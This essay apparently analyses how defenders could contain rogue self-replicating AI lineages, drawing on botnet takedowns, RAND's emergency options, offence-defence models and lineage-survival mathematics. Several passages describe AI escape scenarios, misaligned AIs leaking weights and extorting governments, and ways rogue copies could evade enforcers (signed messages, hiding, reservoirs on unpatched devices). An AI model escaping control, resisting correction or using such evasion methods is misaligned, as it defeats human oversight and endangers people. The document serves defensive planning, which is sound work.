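The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national and other domains. The alliance had less than three weeks to get over 100 countries to cooperate before the new lists came into use, and it largely succeeded. But the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other without using the addresses, and it reached nearly a million computers despite the blocking. The botnet's only known use was to install spam software and fake antivirus programs in the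 spring of 2009.

The clean-up went badly. Microsoft had fixed the flaw about four weeks before Conficker appeared, but one security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Later versions of the worm switched off antivirus programs and blocked the websites of companies that could help remove it. An infected USB stick could reinfect an office whose computers had just been cleaned. A year after the outbreak began, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried the early versions, and members of the alliance considered this their biggest failure.

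Conficker was on about 6.5 million machines when the alliance neutralised the botnet and 1.7 million at the end of 2011, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft* (2012). Nearly a million were still infected six years after the takeover, a net decline of about 27 per cent a year over the whole period. Defenders removed the worm somewhat faster than that, because it was still infecting new machines. Even so, a rogue AI lineage that doubled every three days would grow at about 270 times the rate at which Conficker declined.

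Police did better with Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware. It infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities from eight countries had taken control of its servers that January. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which cut infected computers off from the criminals. The computers were due to download this file at their next Emotet update. SecurityWeek reported that an uninstall command from the police then took effect on roughly a million machines on 25 April 2021.

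The FBI later used a similar method against Qakbot, another program for delivering malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how agents identified more than 700,000 infected computers, redirected the botnet's traffic through FBI servers and had the computers download an uninstaller.

Emotet returned on 14 November 2021, less than seven months after the mass uninstall. By March 2022, it had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022). That was 8 per cent of the earlier total. It came back through computers infected with TrickBot, another criminal group's malware, which Emotet had once helped to spread. Those computers and the criminals who still had Emotet's code formed a *reservoir*, a place where a target survives out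 of the defenders' reach and from which it can return.

Kimwolf, the botnet of cheap television boxes and similar devices, began in October 2025 as an offshoot of an older botnet, Aisuru. CyberScoop reports that it spread by abusing residential proxy networks, which route customers' internet traffic through household devices. This let it reach devices that a home router would normally shield. On 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the flaw Kimwolf was using, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) says this slowed the botnet's spread somewhat.

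On 19 March, the United States, Germany and Canada announced an operation against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected more than 3 million devices, according to *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (Tsvetkova, 2026). Akamai, which helped with the operation, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf together included 1 to 4 million devices, so even the defenders knew the number only roughly. Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* reports that US authorities seized domains and servers. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity. But these measures don't repair the television boxes, and another worm can still take over any that remain vulnerable.

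These operations were slow compared with the growth of a worm. Kimwolf's servers were seized about five months after the botnet appeared. In that time, a worm that doubled every three days could double about 50 times if it had enough targets. The FBI had been investigating Emotet since 2017, when, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021), the malware disabled a North Carolina school district's network for weeks and cost the district $1.4 million. AI could speed up the technical work, but investigators would still need warrants and help from foreign police.

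A bigger difference is that botnets depend on commands from their operators. Once the alliance had cut Conficker off from its author, most infected machines did little harm beyond trying to infect others. An AI worm copy with its own model can plan its next attack without a server, so cutting it off doesn't make it harmless. Defenders would have to rely on cleaning infected machines, which is what they did worst against Conficker.

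The trick that worked on Emotet could still help if the copies took updates from a common source. If they shared notes on a message board, as OpenAI's agents did, police could use it to feed them false information. But careful copies could sign their messages cryptographically and ignore any without a valid signature. Conficker's author used encryption to stop anyone who registered one of the worm's addresses from taking over the botnet.

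Removing most of a lineage may also gain little time. Suppose police clean 99 per cent of its machines in one night and the surviving copies keep doubering every three days. The lineage will be back to its old size in 20 days. Cleaning 99.9 per cent delays this to 30 days, because each tenfold cut in survivors adds about ten days. Police would gain much more time by also closing the security holes the copies had used, since the survivors would then have to find new ones.

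### Defensive software that spreads by itself

A defensive program could follow a worm from machine to machine, as Kephart's kill signal was meant to. People have released programs like this without the machine owners' permission. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Within days, an unknown person released Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004.

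Welchia sent out so many test messages to find new machines that it clogged networks. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours. An organisation that had patched most of its computers could still suffer, because a few infected ones produced enough traffic to slow the rest.

In October 2016, researchers discovered Hajime, a worm that competed for household devices with Mirai, a botnet that criminals used to overwhelm websites with traffic. Both got in by trying factory-set passwords. Hajime then closed some of the entry points that Mirai used and displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a "white hat" (a well-meaning hacker). In 2017, the security company Kaspersky estimated that Hajime was on about 300,000 devices. Researchers found no attack code in it, but its author could have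 added some at any time.

Hajime protected a device only until the next restart, because it ran only in temporary memory. It left the factory password unchanged, so after a restart the first worm to reach the device could infect it. Welchia's fix survived a restart, but installing it meant changing a stranger's computer without knowing what the computer was used for.

Enforcer AI could be more careful than either program by limiting its own traffic and working out what a machine does before restarting it. But the variety of household devices, which made installation difficult in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, would make cleaning difficult too. A cleaning program that broke only 1 in 1,000 of two million devices would still break 2,000, and some of those might be alarm systems or medical equipment.

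### RAND's emergency options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper published by the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a rogue AI that threatened catastrophe worldwide. The paper covers specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, but not local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

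One of the AI tools, "digital vermin", would crowd the rogue AI off its hardware by copying itself onto computers and using up processing time on pointless calculations. Vermeer credits the idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. The vermin would have to break into machines the rogue AI already held and evolve quickly enough that it couldn't delete them, though Vermeer thinks a sufficiently capable rogue AI might still delete them. An off switch would be desirable but optional, because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without one, the vermin would themselves be replicators that nobody could stop. The owner of an infected computer would also gain little, since the vermin would take up the computer's capacity just as the rogue AI had.

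The other tool, "hunter/killer AI", would follow the rogue AI onto infected machines and remove it, much as enforcer AI would. Vermeer doubts that it could be both effective and controllable, since a hunter that has to stay within limits might lose to an opponent that doesn't. However, Vermeer suggests that the hunter might make up for these limits by using whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever computing power it could find. The coalition's enormous lead in chips supports this, although it helps less on a television box that the hunter can't reach from outside. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

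An internet shutdown could target the system that directs traffic between networks. If the large companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.

Another target is the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this the easier option because twelve organisations run the system's root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired. Most people would then be unable to reach websites, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses could still connect to them.

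Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. Networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Vermeer therefore considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible. Any of these methods would at best contain a rogue AI. Copies already running on hijacked devices could wait until the connection came back, and people would have to coordinate the AI's removal without the internet.

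A shutdown would also depend on people obeying the order to disconnect. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, Anestrand's comparison of fictional scenarios, describes one in which law-abiding companies disconnect, causing a global recession, while many smaller networks keep running. Fiction can't show how likely this is, but rogue AI would look for hosts who ignored the order.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics and power grids. Each strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much damage it would do without trying it. The attack could also cripple human efforts to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer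 concludes that this option may not be viable.

Governments would need to know what they were fighting before doing anything so drastic. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants acted as the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. They did not learn until about a week into the simulated crisis that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker was one of their main needs, because the international response depended on it.

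Vermeer suggests combining the options in layers, perhaps starting with hunter AI, then shutting down the internet, and using pulses as a last resort. The first two could conflict, because shutting down the internet would also cut the hunter AI off from the machines it was cleaning. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and try to prevent such a crisis.

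### Bargaining instead of removal

Vermeer did not assess deterrence or persuasion, but expected them to be critical parts of an overall strategy. In Anestrand's variant of *AI 2027*, governments eventually tolerate most rogue AI because they can't remove it all without closing most data centres. The rogue population reaches about 100,000 in November 2026 and a million in early 2027. About 70 per cent of these AIs mainly earn money, and governments concentrate on the 3 per cent with destructive goals. Some countries ban payments to rogue AI, while others welcome the extra workers. The story ends with two power blocs sharing the solar system in a "negotiated coexistence" overseen by superintelligent AI. The story's dates have already proved too early, since no self-sustaining lineage was known in October 2026.

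A deal with rogue AI, unlike simple tolerance, would set conditions. For example, a rogue AI that earns its money honestly could be offered a legal place to run if it registered and stopped copying itself. It would have little reason to accept unless staying rogue was dangerous, so the deal would depend on effective policing. The offer might also encourage other AI systems to escape in the hope of getting similar terms.

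*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario written with the team behind the original *AI 2027*, describes a bargain in more detail. A misaligned AI called Agent-4 escapes, leaks its weights and persuades over a dozen governments to run it. It and Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI, gain control of conventional weapons and start developing biological ones. The two AIs then offer to leave Earth to Elara-3, an aligned American AI, in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts, and the White House goes along with the deal.

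These terms are very generous to the rogue side. Not long before the negotiations, the two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. If that was still right and fighting did no damage, humans who refused the deal would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping everything, so they should accept a guaranteed quarter only if they valued it at least 90 per cent as much as the whole. The scenario's justification is that humans are averse to risk and that a war would kill many people, while the misaligned AIs care much less about the destruction. An AI that can credibly threaten mass death can therefore demand far more than its chance of winning would justify.

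A lineage running on hijacked television boxes would be much harder to bargain with than Agent-4. Its copies might have no shared leader, a copy that made an agreement couldn't force the others to keep it, and later versions might have different goals.

Even with a single negotiating partner, somebody has to enforce the deal. In the scenario, the three AIs design a fourth to do this. It runs on special chips that take nearly a year to make in sufficient numbers. Until the first chips arrive, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing and watch for hidden data centres and weapons laboratories. During those months, the deal costs about as much as the mass shutdown that governments in Anestrand's story ruled out as unaffordable.

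## Does attack or defence have the advantage?

Neither side has the advantage everywhere. AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but people still fix them slowly, which helps attackers for now. This could reverse if defenders fixed nearly every flaw before attackers found it. Defenders are probably in a worse position against engineered disease, where one failure could also do far more harm.

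### The balance as a ratio of costs

The *offence–defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar spent on attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it for wars over territory as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the defender can offset each dollar spent on attack with about 33 cents.

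How much the aligned coalition's wealth helps depends on the ratio of resources needed for defence to those needed for attack. With 1 per cent of the world's AI computing, enforcers would have about 17 times as much as a rogue lineage funded by $200 million a year from fraud. They could win if defence took ten times the resources of attack, but not if it took 50 times. The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't help here, because being able to attack a rival's power grid doesn't protect one's own.

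The relative cost of attack and defence differs between domains. Changing a stolen password costs almost nothing, whereas vaccinating a population may cost far more than releasing a virus. It also depends on how much the defender has already spent. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can go round it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. France's fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940.

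### Why more spending can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides spend more. In their model of computer security, a system contains *N* unknown flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If attackers spend *A* and defenders spend *D*, and neither exceeds *N*, the number of usable flaws that attackers can expect is

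*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides spend the same amount. If each side spends 10 units, attackers can expect 9 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 at 50 units each, then falls to 9 at 90 units and zero at 100. Extra spending helps attackers at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later it helps defenders because few flaws remain that defenders haven't found.

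The same formula gives the cost of a single usable flaw.

| Defenders' effort | Attackers' effort for one usable flaw | Defenders' effort per unit of attackers' |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 100 | 1 |

A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee a successful defence when defenders find only about half the flaws. Defenders who outspend attackers 17 to 1 and find 50 of the 100 flaws still leave attackers about 1.5 usable flaws on average. At the same spending ratio, defenders who find 99 leave about 0.06.

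Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions and expected it wherever defenders can fully cover every point of attack. They doubted that this was possible in missile defence, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would interfere with one another. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 90 per cent of the time, on average one missile gets through in a salvo of ten and ten get through in a salvo of 100, so more spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker.

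The software model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add flaws constantly, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones appear. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders.

A third assumption, which matters more in 2026, is that a flaw becomes harmless once a defender finds it. In practice, somebody still has to fix it. If defenders fix only a fraction *p* of the flaws they find and both sides spend *x*, attackers can expect *x*(1 − *px*/*N*) usable flaws. When *p* is below one half, that number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw, so the model never reaches the later stage in which spending favours defenders.

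### Byrnes's case that good AI would lose

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that powerful, well-behaved AI would often fail to protect the world from out-of-control AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Byrnes gave four reasons: attack is easier than defence, people would not trust good AI enough, good AI would lack resources, and defenders would need to prevent bad AI from arising.

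Attack may be easier because destroying things usually takes less work than protecting them, and a defender has to guard every entrance while an attacker needs only one. The best reply is that a rogue AI usually needs things to keep working. A lineage on hijacked devices needs their electricity and internet connections, so it can't simply wreck them. It also has to stay hidden on every device, while an enforcer may need only one trace to start finding the rest. And one software patch can close an entrance on every machine that installs it. None of this helps against an AI that wants destruction or gets its way by threatening it.

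Aligned AI is at a disadvantage because it has to obey the law and its owners may not trust it to do everything the law allows, while a rogue AI ignores both limits. A security company's AI can clean a client's servers but not a stranger's infected router. According to TNW (2026), a person has to approve every patch in a scanning scheme that Anthropic announced in August.

But defenders who have the owners' cooperation get source code, passwords and the off switch without stealing them. Companies can also relax restrictions for people they trust, and Anthropic offers vetted security teams several levels of access to its models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated hacking tasks. For teams with permission to attack networks to test them, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.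 For teams approved only for defensive work, the safeguards blocked 46. Trusted defenders can therefore avoid nearly all of this handicap, but someone has to decide whom to trust, and Anthropic's approval doesn't entitle them to enter a router without its owner's permission.

The claim that good AI would lack resources looks weak when applied to computing power, because the coalition leads in chips. The claim is stronger for skilled human attention, which became scarce within weeks of AI starting to report software flaws in large numbers.

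If one rogue AI could do irreversible harm before anyone responded, defenders would have to prevent every such system from starting, including those built on open-weight models. However, a rogue lineage would probably start small. One that doubled every few days would leave defenders weeks to act, although OpenAI needed about eight weeks to understand the warning signs in its own systems. Defenders would also have to keep catching new lineages as they appeared.

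Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. That left three extreme measures, which Byrnes thought people were unlikely to carry out: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building an enormous defence system after an AI catastrophe, or relying on friendly AI that does not accept correction. Such an AI could act without waiting for human approval, but it would no longer count as aligned AI, and if its values were slightly wrong, people could not fix them.

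The argument is about systems far more capable than the worms of 2026, so current evidence can't settle it. But that evidence is relevant to how quickly defenders can use AI's help.

### What AI found in the world's software

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability. The effort, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

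Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July.

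Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguished two skills, one of which is exploiting a flaw, or turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a real jump, and it helps attackers most directly, though defenders also use trial attacks to confirm that a flaw is genuine.

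The other skill is finding flaws, where the practical gain was unclear. In May, 21 large organisations published 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so the rise may partly reflect more searching, not better searching. The security company AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, attackers do not need a frontier model to find many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

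That second advantage is open to doubt. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among flaws assessed by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Exaggerated ratings waste the time of the people who decide what to fix first.

The most encouraging case for defenders is curl, a widely used program for transferring data that people and AI tools had already checked many times. Mythos Preview produced five reports about it, only one of which described a real security flaw, and that flaw was of low severity. Anthropic later offered maintainers a scanning service whose reports they check themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that, of the service's 34 published reports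 about curl, the maintainers had rejected 19 by November, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet decided on nine. This roughly fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which implies that even a much stronger searcher would find few new flaws in a program whose defenders have already found nearly all of them, but most software has been checked far less than curl.

Mythos Preview's performance against alert defenders is less certain. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

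### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Dealing with software flaws now takes longer than finding them. People still do much of the work of checking each flaw, telling the maintainers, and writing, releasing and installing a fix. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

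The backlog had grown by 2 November, when a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94 per cent real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. The list of unfixed flaws is also a danger, since anyone who stole it would have thousands of leads for new attacks.

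VulnCheck, a security company, gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, based on Anthropic's public record of individual findings. Even by the dashboard's figure, maintainers had fixed only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, because some of the reports were recent and maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public. But it is well below the half that defenders need in the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If it stayed that low, further searching by both sides would keep helping attackers.

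Companies that own their code patch flaws much faster. Over three weeks in spring, business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source software's reliance on volunteers, who also have to coordinate each disclosure. AI can write patches for volunteers too, but The Hacker News cites research showing that these patches can introduce new flaws, so people have to check them. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

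A fix does not protect a machine until somebody installs it, and releasing it can show attackers where the flaw is. The security company Rapid7 found that attackers usually begin exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Owners are much slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the credit-rating company Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The two companies studied different samples, but the gap between their figures is about 80 days. A worm that doubled every three days would run out of vulnerable machines long before owners had patched half of them.

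Attackers have not yet made much use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing and knew of attacks using only two. One of these, described in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026), lets an intruder bypass the login of the file-sharing program Rejetto HFS and run commands. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher concluded in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This is good news about the first few months but weaker evidence about later ones, since most of the suspected flaws are still secret and attackers have plenty of older flaws to use.

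Well-maintained software may therefore come to resemble curl, with few flaws left for an attacker to find. But cheap television boxes that get no updates would stay vulnerable however many flaws defenders discovered, and rogue lineages would collect there. Enforcers would then have less of the internet to search, but the remaining machines would belong to the owners least likely to help.

### Disease, infrastructure and persuasion

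Engineered disease probably favours attack. A pathogen copies itself, so one release can force defenders to protect billions of people, and they can't quickly make people immune to a new disease. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, won emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

Defenders have their best chances of stopping a pathogen before it is released. A rogue AI can't handle materials itself, so it would need somebody to obtain DNA, grow the pathogen and spread it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. After a release, masks and filtered air work even against a pathogen that nobody has identified, but a full defence would require protecting most indoor spaces this way, which would be expensive. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would endanger itself by killing them,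 so it would have a reason to hold back, but it could miscalculate.

Both attackers and defenders have advantages when the target is physical infrastructure. Operators can disconnect a power station's controls from the internet and run some equipment by hand, and an attacker has to learn how each plant works. But industrial equipment stays in use for decades, and stopping it to install a patch is costly. Replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, so an attack that succeeds only briefly can do lasting damage.

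With physical weapons, the advantage depends on whether defenders can fill the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible, but far from certain, that defensive drones could do this where missiles could not, because drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn. This would require governments to trust AI with weapons.

Persuasion seems to favour attack because an AI can write a different lie for every person at almost no cost, while nobody can monitor every conversation. But people can protect themselves with simple rules, such as requiring two signatures for a large payment. AI can also help spot fraud. At a bank taking part in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a $1.5 million transfer after a fraudster took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

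Such measures protect people's money better than their opinions. Aligned AI could try to out-argue a rogue AI that spreads propaganda, but the more skilfully it did so, the closer it would come to manipulating the people it is meant to obey.

### When one domain is enough

Defenders may lose even if they are strong in most domains. If success in one domain were enough for a takeover, an attacker could ignore the others. For example, an AI that could credibly threaten everybody with a pathogen would not need to break into well-defended computers.

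The usual answer is layered defence, which safety engineers compare to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Four independent layers that each stop 80 per cent of attacks let through only 1 in 625. That figure depends on the layers failing for different reasons.

Each layer also helps only against the kind of attack it blocks. Suppose those four layers protect computer networks, while a single layer that stops 80 per cent of attacks protects against engineered disease. An attacker able to choose would use disease and succeed one time in five. A fifth layer on the networks would add almost nothing, so defenders should spend their next dollar on the weakest domain, even if they know another one better.

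Many dangerous plans involve several domains, though, and this favours defenders because they can stop a plan by blocking any one stage of it. To use a pathogen, a rogue AI might have to raise money, deceive a DNA supplier, recruit someone with a laboratory and keep the plan secret. If it had an even chance at each of those four stages, it would succeed 1 time in 16.

The argument that one domain is enough is therefore most convincing for attacks that an AI can carry out entirely by computer. Spreading to more television boxes is such an attack, but it falls far short of a takeover. The worst attacks would involve computers that control weapons or dangerous industrial processes, and the owners can keep many of those computers off the internet.

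## If rogue lineages keep appearing, will one eventually get through?

If rogue lineages keep appearing and each has the same small chance of taking hold, one eventually will. With 100 new lineages a year, the average wait is ten years if that chance is 1 in 1,000, but a thousand years if it is 1 in 100,000. But the chance could fall quickly enough that no lineage ever takes hold, and defenders might be able to push back one that did.

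A common worry is that defenders must succeed every time, while a rogue lineage has to succeed only once. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs opposing arguments about AI risk, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about superintelligent AI. He compares permanent control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He adds that people can recover from mistakes in ordinary cybersecurity but would get no second chance with an existential risk. For the argument to apply to enforcer AI, some lineage must eventually get through, and people must be unable to recover when it does.

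### How small chances add up

A lineage is *established* once it is so large or spread out that it is unlikely to die out. Suppose new lineages arise at a rate of *r* a year and each becomes established with probability *p*, independently of the others. Over *T* years, an average of *rpT* lineages become established, and the chance that none does is

exp(−*rpT*).

The table assumes 100 new lineages a year.

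| Chance that a lineage becomes established, *p* | Average wait for the first | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 0.7 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 years | 61 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 years | 95 per cent |

No self-sustaining lineage is known, so *p* can't be estimated from past cases. This uncertainty makes the outlook better than it would be if *p* were known to equal its average value. If *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the chance of 50 years without an established lineage is 48 per cent. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives only 8 per cent. Fifty years without one would also raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to 99 per cent.

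*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on whether extinction risk is a reason to discount the far future, makes a similar point. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. The essay argues that this estimate is much too pessimistic, partly because nobody can be sure that the rate is constant or that high.

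### What decides whether one lineage survives

Suppose each running copy makes new copies at a rate *b*, and enforcers remove each copy at a rate *d*. (Here *d* is the removal rate, not the growth advantage it stood for earlier.) The next thing to happen to a lone copy is removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After it copies itself, the lineage dies out only if both copies' lines do. If *q* is the chance that one copy's line dies out, then

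*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*. If copies multiply faster than enforcers remove them, the line dies out with probability *d*/*b*. Otherwise, it is certain to die out.

At *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.08 a day, a single founder's line dies out 80 per cent of the time. With ten founders, all the lines die out only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Enforcers who start when there are ten copies therefore face much worse odds than those who start when there is one, even if they work equally fast.

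Enforcers gain surprisingly little from removing copies almost as fast as they multiply. To hold *p* down to 1 in 1,000 against copies that multiply at 0.10 a day, they would need a removal rate of 0.0999 a day, and a slightly higher rate would reduce *p* to zero. A very small *p* is therefore more likely to mean that most lineages have no chance and a rare few have a good one. If 1 lineage in 10,000 hides well enough to lower its removal rate to 0.08, and enforcers remove the rest faster than they multiply, *p* is 1 in 50,000. Defenders should worry more about the rogue AI that is hardest to remove than about the typical one.

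The threshold also sets a time limit for enforcers, who must remove the average copy within about 1.44 times the time the population would otherwise take to double. The limit is a little over four days for a worm that doubles every three days, and 76 minutes for the 53-minute doubling time in Palisade's simulation.

If copies cooperate, the threshold could depend on the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents. In one example, a group of 16 succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts but needs 20 per cent to replace its losses, so it shrinks. Each doubling in size cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, so groups larger than about 463 grow. Ecologists call this kind of size threshold a strong Allee effect.

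The figure of 463 is only an illustration, and it depends heavily on how much cooperation helps. The threshold would be about 86 if doubling the group helped twice as much, and about 13,400 if it helped half as much. The model also assumes that enforcers remove the same fraction of a large group as of a small one, although a large group should be easier to notice.

Even so, the example exposes a gap in testing. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on hacking-related tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company ran about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. A lineage that starts with one copy is very unlikely to reach the threshold of 463 by luck while enforcers remove copies faster than they multiply. At *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.12, it has about 1 chance in 45,000 of ever reaching 50. But a company could accidentally start a lineage above the threshold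 by losing control of a large group at once, and about 1,200 agents found one another during OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

### Control without eradication

At *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.12 a day, every lineage dies out, but new ones keep replacing them. A lineage averages six copies, including the founder, and each copy lasts a little over eight days on average. If 100 founders appear each year at a steady rate, about 14 copies are therefore running on an average day. In general, the average number of copies running is the daily rate of new founders divided by *d* − *b*.

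Enforcers would make about 600 removals a year, and some copies would still be running on all but two or three days, yet no lineage would become established. This is *control*, which means holding a target at a low level, rather than *eradication*, which means removing it everywhere for good. In this model, defenders can maintain control indefinitely without succeeding every time, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies multiply.

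How safe this is depends on how far the removal rate stays above 0.10. If it fell from 0.12 to 0.101, the average number of copies would rise from 14 to about 274. If it fell below 0.10, the population would grow until it ran out of targets. Removing copies within about eight days would also be far faster than the clean-up of Conficker, which took years.

Enforcers can often recover from a temporary lapse. If the removal rate dropped to 0.06 for a month, the 14 copies would become about 60, and enforcers would soon bring the number back down. If the lapse lasted six months, there would be about 27,500 copies, and normal enforcement would take more than a year to return them to the old level. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that a temporary imbalance is enough for disaster, using the example of a Superman who is usually, but not always, stronger than Lex Luthor. That is convincing if the attacker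 can do irreversible harm during the lapse, but slow lineages leave time to recover.

### When the danger is temporary

A rogue lineage will eventually become established if the yearly risk stays constant, but may never do so if the risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to about 0.144 over all future time, so the chance that no lineage ever becomes established is exp(−0.144), or about 87 per cent. This chance falls to 49 per cent if the risk takes 50 years to halve, and to 24 per cent if it takes a century.

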